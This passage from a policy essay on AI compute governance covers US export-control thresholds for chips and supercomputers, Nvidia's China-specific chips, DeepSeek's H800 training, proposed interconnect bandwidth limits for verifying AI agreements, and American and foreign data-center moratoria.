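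Enforcement relied heavily on exporters. The 1996 system left them to judge whether a buyer had military links, and in 1997 several American computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user without a license, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. Congress then required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before such sales, and to get a license if the Defense, Energy or State Department objected within ten days. Checking computers after delivery was harder. In January 2002 American officials had yet to complete more than 700 checks in China, where the government decided when they could visit.

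### Why the ceilings kept rising

Officials usually argued that faster computers were becoming too common to control. For the 1996 changes, they relied on a Stanford University study, *Building on the Basics*, by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), which concluded that the government could not effectively control exports of some computers. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study lacked evidence for this conclusion. GAO also told Congress that tier 3 countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and that American manufacturers had reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in those countries.

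The January 2002 increase had even weaker support. A letter from an industry group prompted it. Companies told Defense Department officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, rated at close to 190,000 MTOPS, would soon be on sale in large numbers. The president's report to Congress named ten companies that would sell them by early 2002. When GAO contacted the companies, only Unisys was making one.

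Manufacturers weren't losing many sales to the old limit either. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 license applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and approved all but one. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such computers to China, Russia or India that year.

Defense officials told GAO that they chose 190,000 MTOPS based on the market and what they thought the government could control, not on the military work such computers could do, even though 98% of the Pentagon's own computing needs fell at or below that level. A ceiling on AI computing would face similar pressure, because companies can point to lost sales each year, while the harm it prevents is hard to show.

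### Clusters of ordinary computers

The MTOPS ceilings applied to individual machines, so a buyer could import many computers below the ceiling and connect them. In May 1999 a committee advising the Commerce Department reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. That was two and a half times the tier 3 ceiling the government adopted the following year. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, confirmed the figure and estimated that connecting the computers added only 10% to 30% to their cost. An Indian computing center that the United States had listed as a weapons proliferation risk was advertising its own cluster design.

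GAO concluded in 2000 that the ceilings were ineffective, but in 2002 it was more cautious about clusters. It noted that some countries had struggled to build them and cited a Defense Department analysis that found a cluster could not match a single high-performance computer. Livermore had estimated that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines. Operators without a manufacturer's software had to schedule jobs and move data by hand, and some programs could not be divided among separate computers. The State Department still maintained that clusters had made control impossible.

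The ceilings probably remained somewhat useful for restricting work that was hard to divide among machines. They would barely restrict AI training, which developers already divide among thousands of chips. If each server were limited, developers could buy more servers.

GAO's 2000 review collected a dozen ideas for fixing the system. One was to restrict the switches and interface cards that connect computers. Officials and industry representatives thought this would be extremely difficult because factories around the world made cheap networking equipment. They thought only some of the most advanced equipment could be controlled, because its designs were proprietary and buyers depended on the manufacturer's support. A Pentagon official suggested controlling computers by the bandwidth between their processors and main memory. This would have targeted specialized supercomputers, a market of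 about 300 machines a year, but not clusters.

Another idea was to tie the ceiling to a public list of the world's 500 most powerful computers, so that it would rise automatically, with no new argument over each increase. But like Moolenaar's proposed 10% ceiling for China, this would only have preserved a lead without holding computing power below a fixed level.

In 1998 GAO recommended studying two ways to stop buyers from upgrading their machines, but the agencies examined neither. Officials could have rated each computer at the highest speed it could reach with added processors, or required manufacturers to modify it so that no one could add them.

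By 2006 the government had replaced MTOPS with a new unit, weighted teraflops, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). The ceiling on whole computers still exists. In 2023 it was 29 weighted teraflops and about to rise to 70.

### The two tests of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added separate limits for AI chips and for supercomputers. A chip needed a license for China only if it met both of these conditions:

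- Its total processing performance (TPP), a name that BIS adopted only in 2023, was at least 4,800.
- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, adding up all its connections in both directions but leaving out those to ordinary working memory.

A chip could reach a TPP of 4,800 with 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The second condition covered any chip that someone could program to reach 600 GB/s, so a manufacturer could not avoid it by limiting the connection speed in software that a customer could change.

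The bandwidth condition presumably exempted fast chips not designed for large clusters, such as those in gaming PCs. It also let manufacturers sell China chips of any processing speed, as long as the chips' connections were slow enough.

The supercomputer limit addressed the 1990s loophole by counting the combined speed of everything in one place. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 petaflops (10^17 FLOP/s) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic meters). That is the volume of 400 racks, each 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet. The volume could include the empty space between racks and the floors above and below. Exporters needed a license for chips and certain other items if they knew the items would go into such a machine in China, and BIS would normally deny it.

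An H100 performs about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so roughly 1,500 of them within the volume specified by the definition would count as a supercomputer. The definition therefore limited how densely owners could pack their chips, but not how many they could connect. An owner could avoid meeting it by placing fewer than four H100s in each rack's worth of space. A cluster of 100,000 would need about 40,000 square meters of floor, which is expensive but possible for a large data center. A limit on a cluster's total speed would have to count all connected chips, wherever they are.

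### The A800 and H800

Nvidia met the chip test by making versions of its leading chips with slower connections to sell in China. The A800 replaced the A100, its main AI chip before the H100, and the H800 replaced the H100. The table gives the speed of NVLink, Nvidia's connection between chips in the same server.

| Chip | TPP | NVLink speed | License needed for China under the 2022 test | Under the 2023 test |
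|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,840 | 900 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,840 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |

The H800 had more than three times the rule's threshold for processing performance, but China could buy it without a license because its total bandwidth was below 600 GB/s. Nvidia could not set NVLink just below 600 GB/s, because the total also included the chip's ordinary connection to the rest of the server, which carries up to 128 GB/s. With NVLink at 400 GB/s, the total was about 528 GB/s.

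Nvidia also slowed the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. The chip test did not require this, since it counted only the precision at which a chip scored highest, but Nvidia may have had the supercomputer definition in mind. Slower 64-bit arithmetic hardly affects AI developers, who train on numbers with fewer bits, so the change mainly hurt scientists who run physical simulations, whom the designers of an AI limit would want to spare.

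### Why the bandwidth test lasted a year

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote its test for which chips need an export license. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some chips outside the 2022 limits could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The new test, which took effect on November 17, covered any data center chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, however slow its connections to other chips. This ended unlicensed sales of the A800 and H800.

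In one reply to public comments, BIS says the bandwidth parameter remains, but the revised test does not include it. The law firm Baker McKenzie says that BIS removed the parameter to counter workarounds.

BIS added a measure called performance density, a chip's TPP divided by the area of its processor in square millimeters. Without it, a buyer could have replaced each restricted chip with several smaller ones that were equally powerful together, the same problem that clusters had posed in the 1990s. The strictest controls now covered chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance density was at least 5.92. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,000 would reach that density if its processor measured less than about 338 mm².

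Dropping the bandwidth test made it harder to avoid restricting gaming chips, because the fastest of them exceed a TPP of 4,800 despite lacking fast connections. BIS exempted chips below 4,800 that manufacturers had not designed or marketed for data centers. For faster gaming chips, and for data center chips somewhat below the strictest limits, a seller could notify BIS, which had 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a license. Whether a chip counted as a gaming chip or an AI chip therefore came to depend partly on its marketing, which is easier to change than its connections.

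Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, made the opposite trade-off from the H800. Nvidia cut most of the H100's arithmetic speed to stay below the new thresholds but kept the NVLink bandwidth, which the rule no longer restricted, at 900 GB/s.

### How DeepSeek trained on the H800

DeepSeek trained one of China's best-known models, DeepSeek-V3, on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and the later *Insights* paper describe how the company's engineers worked with the H800's slower connections.

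Developers often split large models using tensor parallelism, in which several chips share each matrix multiplication. The chips must combine partial results repeatedly within every layer, which requires very fast connections. DeepSeek avoided this method during training because it was inefficient at the H800's NVLink speed. To do without it, its engineers had to reduce how much memory training used.

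They used two methods instead. Pipeline parallelism divided the model's layers into 16 successive stages, with 128 chips each, so chips passed on results only at the end of a stage. DeepSeek-V3 also contains "experts", smaller networks of which only a few process any given piece of text. Expert parallelism spread these across 64 chips in eight servers. This saved memory on each chip but created heavy traffic between servers, because the data for each piece of text had to travel to the chips that held its experts.

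Each server had eight network cards, one per chip, to carry this traffic. Each card was rated at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second, and DeepSeek reports more than 40 gigabytes a second in practice. *Insights* presents the cards as compensation for the slower NVLink.

The engineers then scheduled the work so that chips could process one batch of text while exchanging data for another. With this schedule, called DualPipe, all communication between stages and between experts can take place during calculation, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The team also wrote communication software that used both kinds of connection fully and left more of each chip free for training.

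### What the H800 does not show about tighter limits

DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence that cutting NVLink bandwidth by 56% did not prevent Chinese companies from training strong models. It is much weaker evidence about proposals to stop training altogether with limits hundreds of times lower.

Overlapping data transfer with calculation hides all of the transfer time only if the data arrives before the chips finish calculating. If a training step needs 10 seconds of calculation and 8 seconds of data transfer, and the two can overlap completely, the step takes 10 seconds. If the connections were half as fast, the transfer would take 16 seconds, and so would the step. At a hundredth of the original speed, a limit DeepSeek did not have to work around, the step would take 800 seconds, and the chips would be idle almost 99% of the time unless engineers found a way to send much less data.

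The papers also don't show how much the limit hindered DeepSeek, since neither compares the run with an identical one on H100s. The engineers may have lost very little speed, or they may have spent months recovering speed that the H100 would have given them. Their solution depended on the model's design. A model without experts would have produced different traffic, which another company might have found harder to divide.

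The cluster of 2,048 H800s was small by frontier developers' standards. At 40% of peak speed on 16-bit numbers, it would need almost four years to perform 10^26 FLOP. Larger clusters have more connections between servers to manage, so success with 2,048 chips doesn't guarantee the same efficiency with 100,000. But the H800 was never limited to small clusters, and a company with enough of them could have tried building a larger one.

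DeepSeek's run casts doubt on any limit that relies on today's training methods being inefficient, because its engineers replaced the method that ran poorly on the H800. A lasting bandwidth limit would have to be low enough to work against methods that nobody has developed yet.

### Setting thresholds that last

*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998) lists three conditions for computer export controls to succeed: important military problems require fast computers, countries of concern have the skills to use them, and the computers have features that make control possible. The third condition was the weakest in the 1990s, when many companies made the parts for a cluster. It holds better for AI chips, because TSMC makes nearly all of them.

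But a concentrated supply chain does not make a badly chosen threshold effective. Nvidia complied with the 2022 rule, and its H800 sales to China were legal until the rule changed. The rule required a license only for chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could keep the feature its customers valued most and reduce the other. Requiring a license for chips that exceeded either limit would have prevented this, but it would also have covered more gaming chips.

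Officials took a year to correct the mistake, and the correction applied only to new sales. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, 13 months after unlicensed H800 sales ended. BIS had defended introducing the 2022 rule quickly by arguing that a six-month wait would have let Chinese companies stockpile equipment and parts. The mistake had a similar effect, because companies could buy H800s until officials corrected it.

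Officials could reduce this risk by reviewing each new chip design before its first sale, as BIS does for some chips under its 25-day notification procedure. A manufacturer that designed a chip to fall just below a threshold would still need approval. The history of supercomputer limits suggests that such reviews require technical staff who can test companies' claims. In 2002 the Commerce Department relied on the industry's forecast for the Itanium servers, and senior officials told GAO that the department lacked the resources to study foreign availability itself.

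## Bandwidth limits inside data centers

Newer proposals would set a far lower bandwidth limit than the 2022 rule did, and would apply it at a different point in the network. Chips within a small group, or pod, could still exchange data at full speed, but very little data could pass between pods.

Each pod would hold a complete copy of a model, so inference could continue. Large-scale training would become impractically slow because pods could not combine their corrections quickly. Regulators could therefore let companies keep their chips and serve their customers, but stop them from training large new models.

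### From fixed sets to network switches

In a January 2024 paper, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, proposed building such groups, which they called "fixed sets", into the hardware. According to its subtitle, as given in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper aimed to find technical ways to exempt chips from export controls. If a chip could work only in a small pod, the United States might have less reason to forbid its sale.

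*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how a fixed set of chips could work. Each chip would be authorized to connect only with the others in its pod, and would disable itself if it detected altered firmware or an added chip. At the 9% annual failure rate from Meta's Llama 3 training, a pod of 128 chips would lose about one a month, so the scheme would need a secure way to authorize replacements.

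The same paper describes a more flexible version, in which each chip carries a cryptographic ID and checks the IDs of the chips it communicates with. A regulator could then raise or lower the number of chips allowed to work together. Either version would be vulnerable to a few compromised devices. A developer who broke the security on one chip in each pod could use those chips to pass corrections between pods.

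Sastry and colleagues discussed the same idea in February 2024 as a way to enforce "compute caps". They saw it as more targeted than denying people chips altogether, but called this kind of enforcement highly speculative and left the choice of bandwidth limit to further research.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adapts the fixed set to chips that companies already own. Its version puts the limit in the networking equipment, using a physical switch with a slow setting of 1 megabit a second (125 kB/s) and a fast one of, for example, 400 gigabits a second. Inspectors and cameras would check the switch, so inspectors would not need to see a model's code, weights or data. Pods might also need metal enclosures that block radio signals, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could carry enough data for some kinds of training.

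Scher and Thiergart think this system could be ready in under two years. A government could reverse it quickly by flipping the switches or replacing the equipment. That would be convenient if large training runs became safe, but it would also make the agreement easy to abandon.

### How much data training and inference need

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. They assume that each node, a group of chips holding one copy of the model, sends a two-byte correction for every weight at each training step and receives the same amount back:

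671 × 10^9 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 × 10^12 bytes in each direction

If a step takes 10 seconds, the node's traffic in both directions averages about 2.7 × 10^11 bytes a second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin round this to 10^11.

For inference, they assume a node of 72 chips, each processing 10,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second at two bytes per token:

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 bytes a second

Rounded to 10^6, this figure means training needs about 100,000 times as much bandwidth. The exact numbers matter little at this scale. If a developer spread each copy over ten nodes and each node handled a tenth of the corrections, the difference would still be about 10,000-fold.

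Scher and Thiergart found an even larger difference for Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. A pod of 128 H100s needs 131 GB/s in each direction to train it, but only 85 kB/s to run it, a ratio of about 1.5 million.

### How low the limit has to be

With such a large difference, a limit of 1 GB/s might look safe. Scher and Thiergart instead suggest 125 kB/s, only slightly more than inference needs, because developers can train with much less communication than they normally use. (Under MIRI's draft agreement, links between servers can carry up to 25 gigabits a second, 25,000 times this limit, before they make the servers one cluster.)

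Developers can reduce communication in two main ways. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets each pod train alone for many steps before the pods combine their results. They can also compress the corrections, which one team shrank 117-fold while fine-tuning a model, without making the model worse. Scher and Thiergart assume that each approach could reduce communication 100-fold and that the reductions multiply, which they acknowledge is rough.

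If pods can keep calculating while data is in transit, the slowdown is

slowdown = time to transfer the corrections ÷ computing time between exchanges

The table applies this to a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B in pods of 128 H100s, with 6.2 seconds of computing per step. It compares Scher and Thiergart's limit with the 1 MB/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose for their test cluster.

| Training method | Bandwidth needed | Slowdown at 125 kB/s | Slowdown at 1 MB/s |
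|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange every step | 131 GB/s | 1,000,000 times | 130,000 times |
| Exchange every 100 steps | 1.3 GB/s | 10,000 times | 1,300 times |
| Every 100 steps, compressed 100-fold | 13 MB/s | 105 times | 13 times |
| Every 500 steps, compressed 100-fold | 2.6 MB/s | 21 times | 2.6 times |

A three-month training run would take 26 years if it were 105 times slower, but only about eight months if it were 2.6 times slower. The last row is optimistic for a violator, because waiting 500 steps between exchanges worked about as well as ordinary training for a model with 150 million weights, but less well for one with 1.1 billion. Still, a limit that looks extremely strict for ordinary training would slow the best alternatives only modestly.

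A developer could also use pipeline parallelism, with each pod as one stage. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 128 pods arranged this way under a 125 kB/s limit could train on only 12.5 tokens a second. Compressing the data 100-fold would raise that to 1,250 tokens a second, which is still about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training of Llama.

Limits on bandwidth between pods do not affect training inside a single pod. A pod of 128 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for MIRI's ban, in about seven and a half months. It would need 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Bandwidth limits are therefore better suited to preventing frontier-scale runs than to enforcing a ban as strict as MIRI's.

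### A test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea in July 2026, in a project that Scher supervised. They used two servers, each with two Nvidia A100s, joined by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. For the forbidden work, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model and a smaller Mixtral model, which contains experts like those in DeepSeek-V3. For the permitted work, they generated text with a 70-billion-weight Llama model, images with Stable Diffusion XL and five-second videos with Wan2.2.

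Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 GB/s during training, compared with about 10 kB/s for text inference. Image generation came closest to the proposed limit of 1 MB/s, reaching 700 kB/s at one request every two seconds. Video generation sent data less often because each clip took longer to compute. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also trained the Llama model with DiLoCo, exchanging corrections only every 500 steps, and their monitor still detected the training from its bursts of traffic.

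The monitor raised an alert if traffic stayed above 1 MB/s or exceeded 2 GB in an hour. The second rule could cause false alarms, since a server generating images continuously at 700 kB/s would trigger it after 48 minutes.

The results are hard to extend to a real data center. Inference clusters often spread a large model over dozens of chips in many servers, whereas the models tested fit on one or two chips. The limit would also have to change with pod size. Even if all four chips had shared the image work, a 72-chip pod generating images at the same rate per chip would send about 13 MB/s. The paper's own estimate for DeepSeek-R1, 1.4 MB/s for text alone, is above the limit.

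The test was also not secure. The monitor was software running on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin say an average developer could falsify its reports without much effort. It took a reading only every 15 seconds and covered only the connections used in the experiment. A production version would have to cover every network card and management link.

Loading a model onto the chips in a reasonable time would also exceed the limit. At 1 MB/s, loading DeepSeek-R1 at two bytes per weight would take more than two weeks. At 125 kB/s, Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would let operators switch a pod to full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Developers could also use those periods to exchange corrections, but at 6.2 seconds a step they would have to train for about 28,000 steps in between, far more than the 500 in the DiLoCo tests. Sarbakysh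 and Moskvin suggest loading models from a server that inspectors trust, after checking that the rules allow the model. Because loading only sends data to the chips, inspectors could also block outgoing traffic during loading.

### Reinforcement learning and partial fine-tuning

Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test two common kinds of training that need less communication. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and then learns from the attempts that scored well. Most of the computing is inference, which generates the attempts. A developer could run this inference in monitored pods, where it would look like ordinary customer traffic, and update the weights in a smaller hidden cluster.

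The developer would then have to send the updated model back to the pods. Sending all of DeepSeek-R1 would take more than two weeks at 1 MB/s, which would make this kind of training very slow. But developers can use a method such as LoRA to fine-tune only a small part of a model. If an update changed 0.1% of DeepSeek-R1's weights (an illustrative figure), it would take 22 minutes to send.

A bandwidth limit alone may therefore do little to stop a developer from improving an existing model through reinforcement learning. Inspectors would need a way to check what the pods were generating or to make sure that no hidden cluster existed. Scher and Thiergart foresaw a similar problem if most training compute went into generating data for other models to learn from, since that is also inference.

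### Hardware limiters and Lucid's pods

Another group, Amodo, built a prototype in 2026 that limits the bandwidth of each tray of chips using data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors. Sarbakysh and Moskvin see its success as further evidence that bandwidth limits are practical. A limit enforced by a separate device could be harder to evade than one enforced by software on the operator's server, if inspectors control the device and no other cable leaves the tray.

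Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes larger pods, each an Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs. The design would cap traffic at 1 gigabit a second (125 MB/s) in each direction, 1,000 times Scher and Thiergart's limit, and add a router that sends every request to a randomly chosen pod. Lucid is a vendor and would benefit if governments adopted its design.

The design works only if a pod is too small to train a new frontier model. Lucid considers a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times its estimate for today's largest. Training one copy would take about 480 terabytes of memory, so a developer would have to split the model among at least 16 pods and pass results between them for every token. Because of random routing, only about one in 16 messages would reach a pod that could use it. Lucid estimates that training would take at least 350 times as many GPUs or 350 times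 as long.

An AI research tool produced that estimate, and Lucid had not yet built the system or asked anyone to try to break it. The estimate also depends on inspectors deciding which pods each router serves. If the operator could place all the pods holding the same part of the model behind one router, the slowdown could fall to 25-fold.

Lucid does not claim to stop the training of smaller models. By its figures, a pod has enough high-bandwidth memory to train a model with about 1.7 trillion weights, more than twice as many as DeepSeek-R1. Developers could train such a model across several pods with low-communication methods. Training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B this way would need about 13 MB/s, well within Lucid's limit. Random routing would be much less of an obstacle for such training, because every pod would need the same combined corrections.

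| Proposal | Size of pod | Limit per pod | Limit per chip | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 125 kB/s | 1 kB/s | Calculation |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 A100s | 1 MB/s | 500 kB/s | Software test |
| Lucid Computing | 72 GPUs in one rack | 125 MB/s | 1.7 MB/s | Design |

The limits per chip differ by a factor of more than 1,700. Lucid's limit is so much higher mainly because it leaves room for images and targets only models larger than today's.

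Governments could introduce some of these measures much sooner than others. Unplugging the fast cables between racks needs no new equipment, and Scher and Thiergart think it would work as a temporary measure. But operators would have to keep some connection for customers' requests, and even an ordinary office network can carry 125 MB/s. Software monitors would take a few weeks of engineering, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, but would require trusting the operator. A physical limiter would take longer, because both the operator and the inspectors would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with it.

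Inspectors could get stronger evidence by recording a pod's traffic and rerunning some of the work on another cluster to check that the outputs match. Lucid says this is harder to arrange, because developers would have to trust the second cluster with their models and customers' data. Identical requests can also produce slightly different outputs, which makes cheating harder to recognize. Fixed sets built into chips would probably take the longest, since companies would have to design new chips and wait for them to replace the old ones.

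### Which legitimate uses would suffer

Text services would be affected least, though companies might have to redesign them. Some operators process a customer's prompt on one group of chips and generate the answer on another, which requires moving large intermediate results between the groups. Under a strict limit, both stages would have to fit in one pod. Long tasks by AI agents could slow down because, with random routing, the next request in a conversation would usually reach a pod that had not seen the earlier ones, and that pod would have to process the whole conversation again.

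Image generation, and perhaps audio and video at large scale, would need a higher bandwidth limit or compressed files. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting many pods to text and supervising the others more closely. That would add work for inspectors, because a pod allowed to send images could disguise corrections as images.

Lucid's design would go further and restrict each pod to inference. Developers could no longer debug programs, install software as needed or fine-tune models on it. An AI agent's web searches and code would have to run on other machines. Lucid believes developers could manage this with modest changes to their systems, but expects much more disruption for research.

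A bandwidth limit without exceptions could hurt scientists the most. Weather models and physics simulations divide their calculations among many servers that constantly exchange results, so their traffic can resemble AI training more than inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test such workloads. A weather center would probably need an exemption, and inspectors to confirm that it was not training AI models.

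### Progress in low-communication training

Al Ramiah and colleagues expect bandwidth limits to bring modest benefits at first, but call their long-term usefulness "increasingly questionable". They point to DeepMind research that cut the communication needed for training by two orders of magnitude. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic. They think researchers are unlikely to eliminate the whole difference between training and inference, although regulators may have to adjust the limits over time.

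Regulators can't keep lowering the limit, however, because inference also needs bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart's limit of 125 kB/s is only about 1.5 times what their example pod needs for text. Compressing each token from 17 bits to one would reduce that need to about 5 kB/s and allow a lower limit. But as chips and models process more text each second, they need more bandwidth. DeepSeek-R1 is estimated to need about 20 kB/s per chip, 30 times the figure for Llama. Raising the limit to meet this need would also allow more bandwidth for forbidden training.

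Developers would keep improving low-communication training even if nobody wanted to evade a bandwidth limit, because they already want to train one model across several sites. Methods that work over slow links between cities would also help them train across slow links between pods.

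## Limits on building large data centers

Bandwidth limits are still mostly proposals, but by late 2026 many American towns and one state had restricted building large data centers. Most did so to keep electricity bills down, protect water supplies or prevent noise, not to slow AI. Developers can often meet those objections without giving up any computing capacity, for example by paying for a power plant. A few proposals cite the dangers of AI, most prominently a bill in Congress.

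### The federal moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the US Senate in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a House version in June. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, presents the bill as a pause in AI development for the safety of humanity. The Senate bill opens with warnings from AI researchers and executives, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Many of the other warnings are about lost jobs.

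The bill covers any site where companies develop or run AI models "at scale", which it does not define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts (MW) that use liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to one rack. At 1,000 watts per H100, that is enough for 20 chips, so a rack would reach the threshold with three standard eight-chip servers but not with two. An owner could stay below the rack threshold by spreading air-cooled chips over more racks, but a large AI site would still count as operating "at scale". Connected or adjacent sites under common ownership count as one.

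Construction and upgrades would have to stop on the day the bill became law, even at half-built sites. The bill doesn't define an upgrade. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the congresswoman's office, describes a ban on expanding existing data centers, which might still let owners replace old chips with faster ones. If replacing chips counts as an upgrade, the bill would come close to freezing the country's AI capacity.

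The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, protecting workers from displacement and sharing AI companies' wealth with the public. New data centers could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and nearby communities could reject them. One of the new laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. (A later Congress could simply repeal it without meeting any of these conditions.)

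The bill would also ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country would qualify at first, since few governments approve AI products before release and share the resulting wealth. The export ban has no end date, so it would continue after construction resumed in the United States.

The Energy Department could issue subpoenas and inspect sites to enforce the moratorium. It would publish quarterly reports on each data center's water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages and finances. The reports would not have to include the number of chips or their computing speed, which a regulator worried about dangerous AI would most want.

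Both versions of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* are in committee (LegiScan, 2026) and will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, however, and Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, expects Sanders to try again in January. President Trump, whose administration has promoted data centers, could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

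Some supporters of the bill emphasize different concerns from Sanders. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) describes a press conference on November 17 that Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, hosted for House Democrats. Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine spoke there about energy prices, the grid, and air and water pollution. A coalition like this could settle for rules on electricity and the environment and give up on requiring federal approval of AI products.

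### State and local limits

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that made New York the first state with a data center moratorium. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) explains that the order pauses certain state environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more until officials finish studying their environmental effects. The legislature had passed a bill with a stricter threshold of 20 MW. The order does not affect local permits or projects whose state applications were already complete.

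The order covers buildings that provide data storage and cloud computing, and isn't aimed at AI. It exempts research, education and medical care. The education exemption includes Empire AI, a consortium of universities and research institutions that builds computing capacity specifically for AI.

Maine nearly acted first when its legislature voted to ban data centers above 20 MW until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill in April. Maine Morning Star's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026) reports that Mills considered a moratorium appropriate because of data centers' effects on the environment and electricity rates. She objected to the lack of an exemption for a project in the town of Jay, and Mills (2026) told legislators that the bill would have become law with one.

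Most limits that have taken effect are local. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local data center measures, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The data center industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) instead reports that 46 of 47 restrictions passed. Some of the measures in Illinois and New Jersey were only advisory.

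Ohio had 21 of the 41 data center measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the Ohio cities of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers above 25 MW, and that five others, including Piqua and Urbana, banned all data centers. One Wisconsin community will require voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control among voters' concerns.

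About 80% of voters in Trenton, Ohio, supported limiting new data centers to 25 MW, according to *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts* (Knobel, 2026). The city council had refused to put the measure on the ballot until the state's supreme court ordered it to. *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (Nissley, 2026) reports that the result blocks the city's plan to annex 600 acres for an Amazon data center. It also leaves the future of another site, already under construction, in doubt. The group Conserve Ohio wants to extend the limit statewide and hopes to hold a vote in 2027.

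The conditions for ending each restriction show how little most of them have to do with AI.

| Restriction | Size threshold | Main reasons | When it ends | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bill | AI "at scale", or over 20 MW with dense racks or liquid cooling | AI risk, jobs, electricity, environment | When Congress passes the required laws | In committee |
| New York order | 50 MW | Environment and electricity grid | After the environmental study | In force |
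| Maine bill | Over 20 MW | Environment and electricity rates | November 2027 | Vetoed |
| Trenton charter amendment | Over 25 MW | Local concerns | No set date | Approved |

### Earlier limits in Ireland and Singapore

Ireland restricted data centers years before the American votes, because they were straining its electricity supply. In November 2021 its energy regulator told grid operators to offer data centers connections only if these were consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The regulator had said a moratorium would be inappropriate, but *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, from the law firm William Fry, describes the result as a moratorium in practice. The rule applied to new offers, so companies that already had connection agreements could presumably keep building.

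The regulator replaced the rule in December 2025. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) explains that grid operators now consider whether a data center above 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 MW) can provide its own generating capacity nearby and whether new renewable sources will supply at least 80% of its annual demand. Developers have six years to meet these requirements, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025).

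The same decision says Dublin's grid is under heavy pressure and warns that demand could also grow too fast in Galway, Limerick, Cork and Waterford. The shortage in Dublin may be pushing developers into these other cities, though demand there could have been rising anyway.

Singapore paused approvals of new data centers from 2019 until early 2022, and much of the region's construction has since taken place in neighboring Malaysia. The pause probably contributed to Malaysia's rapid growth but can't explain all of it, since much of the growth came after the pause ended and some of the demand came from Chinese companies renting American chips.

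### Megawatts as a measure of AI capacity

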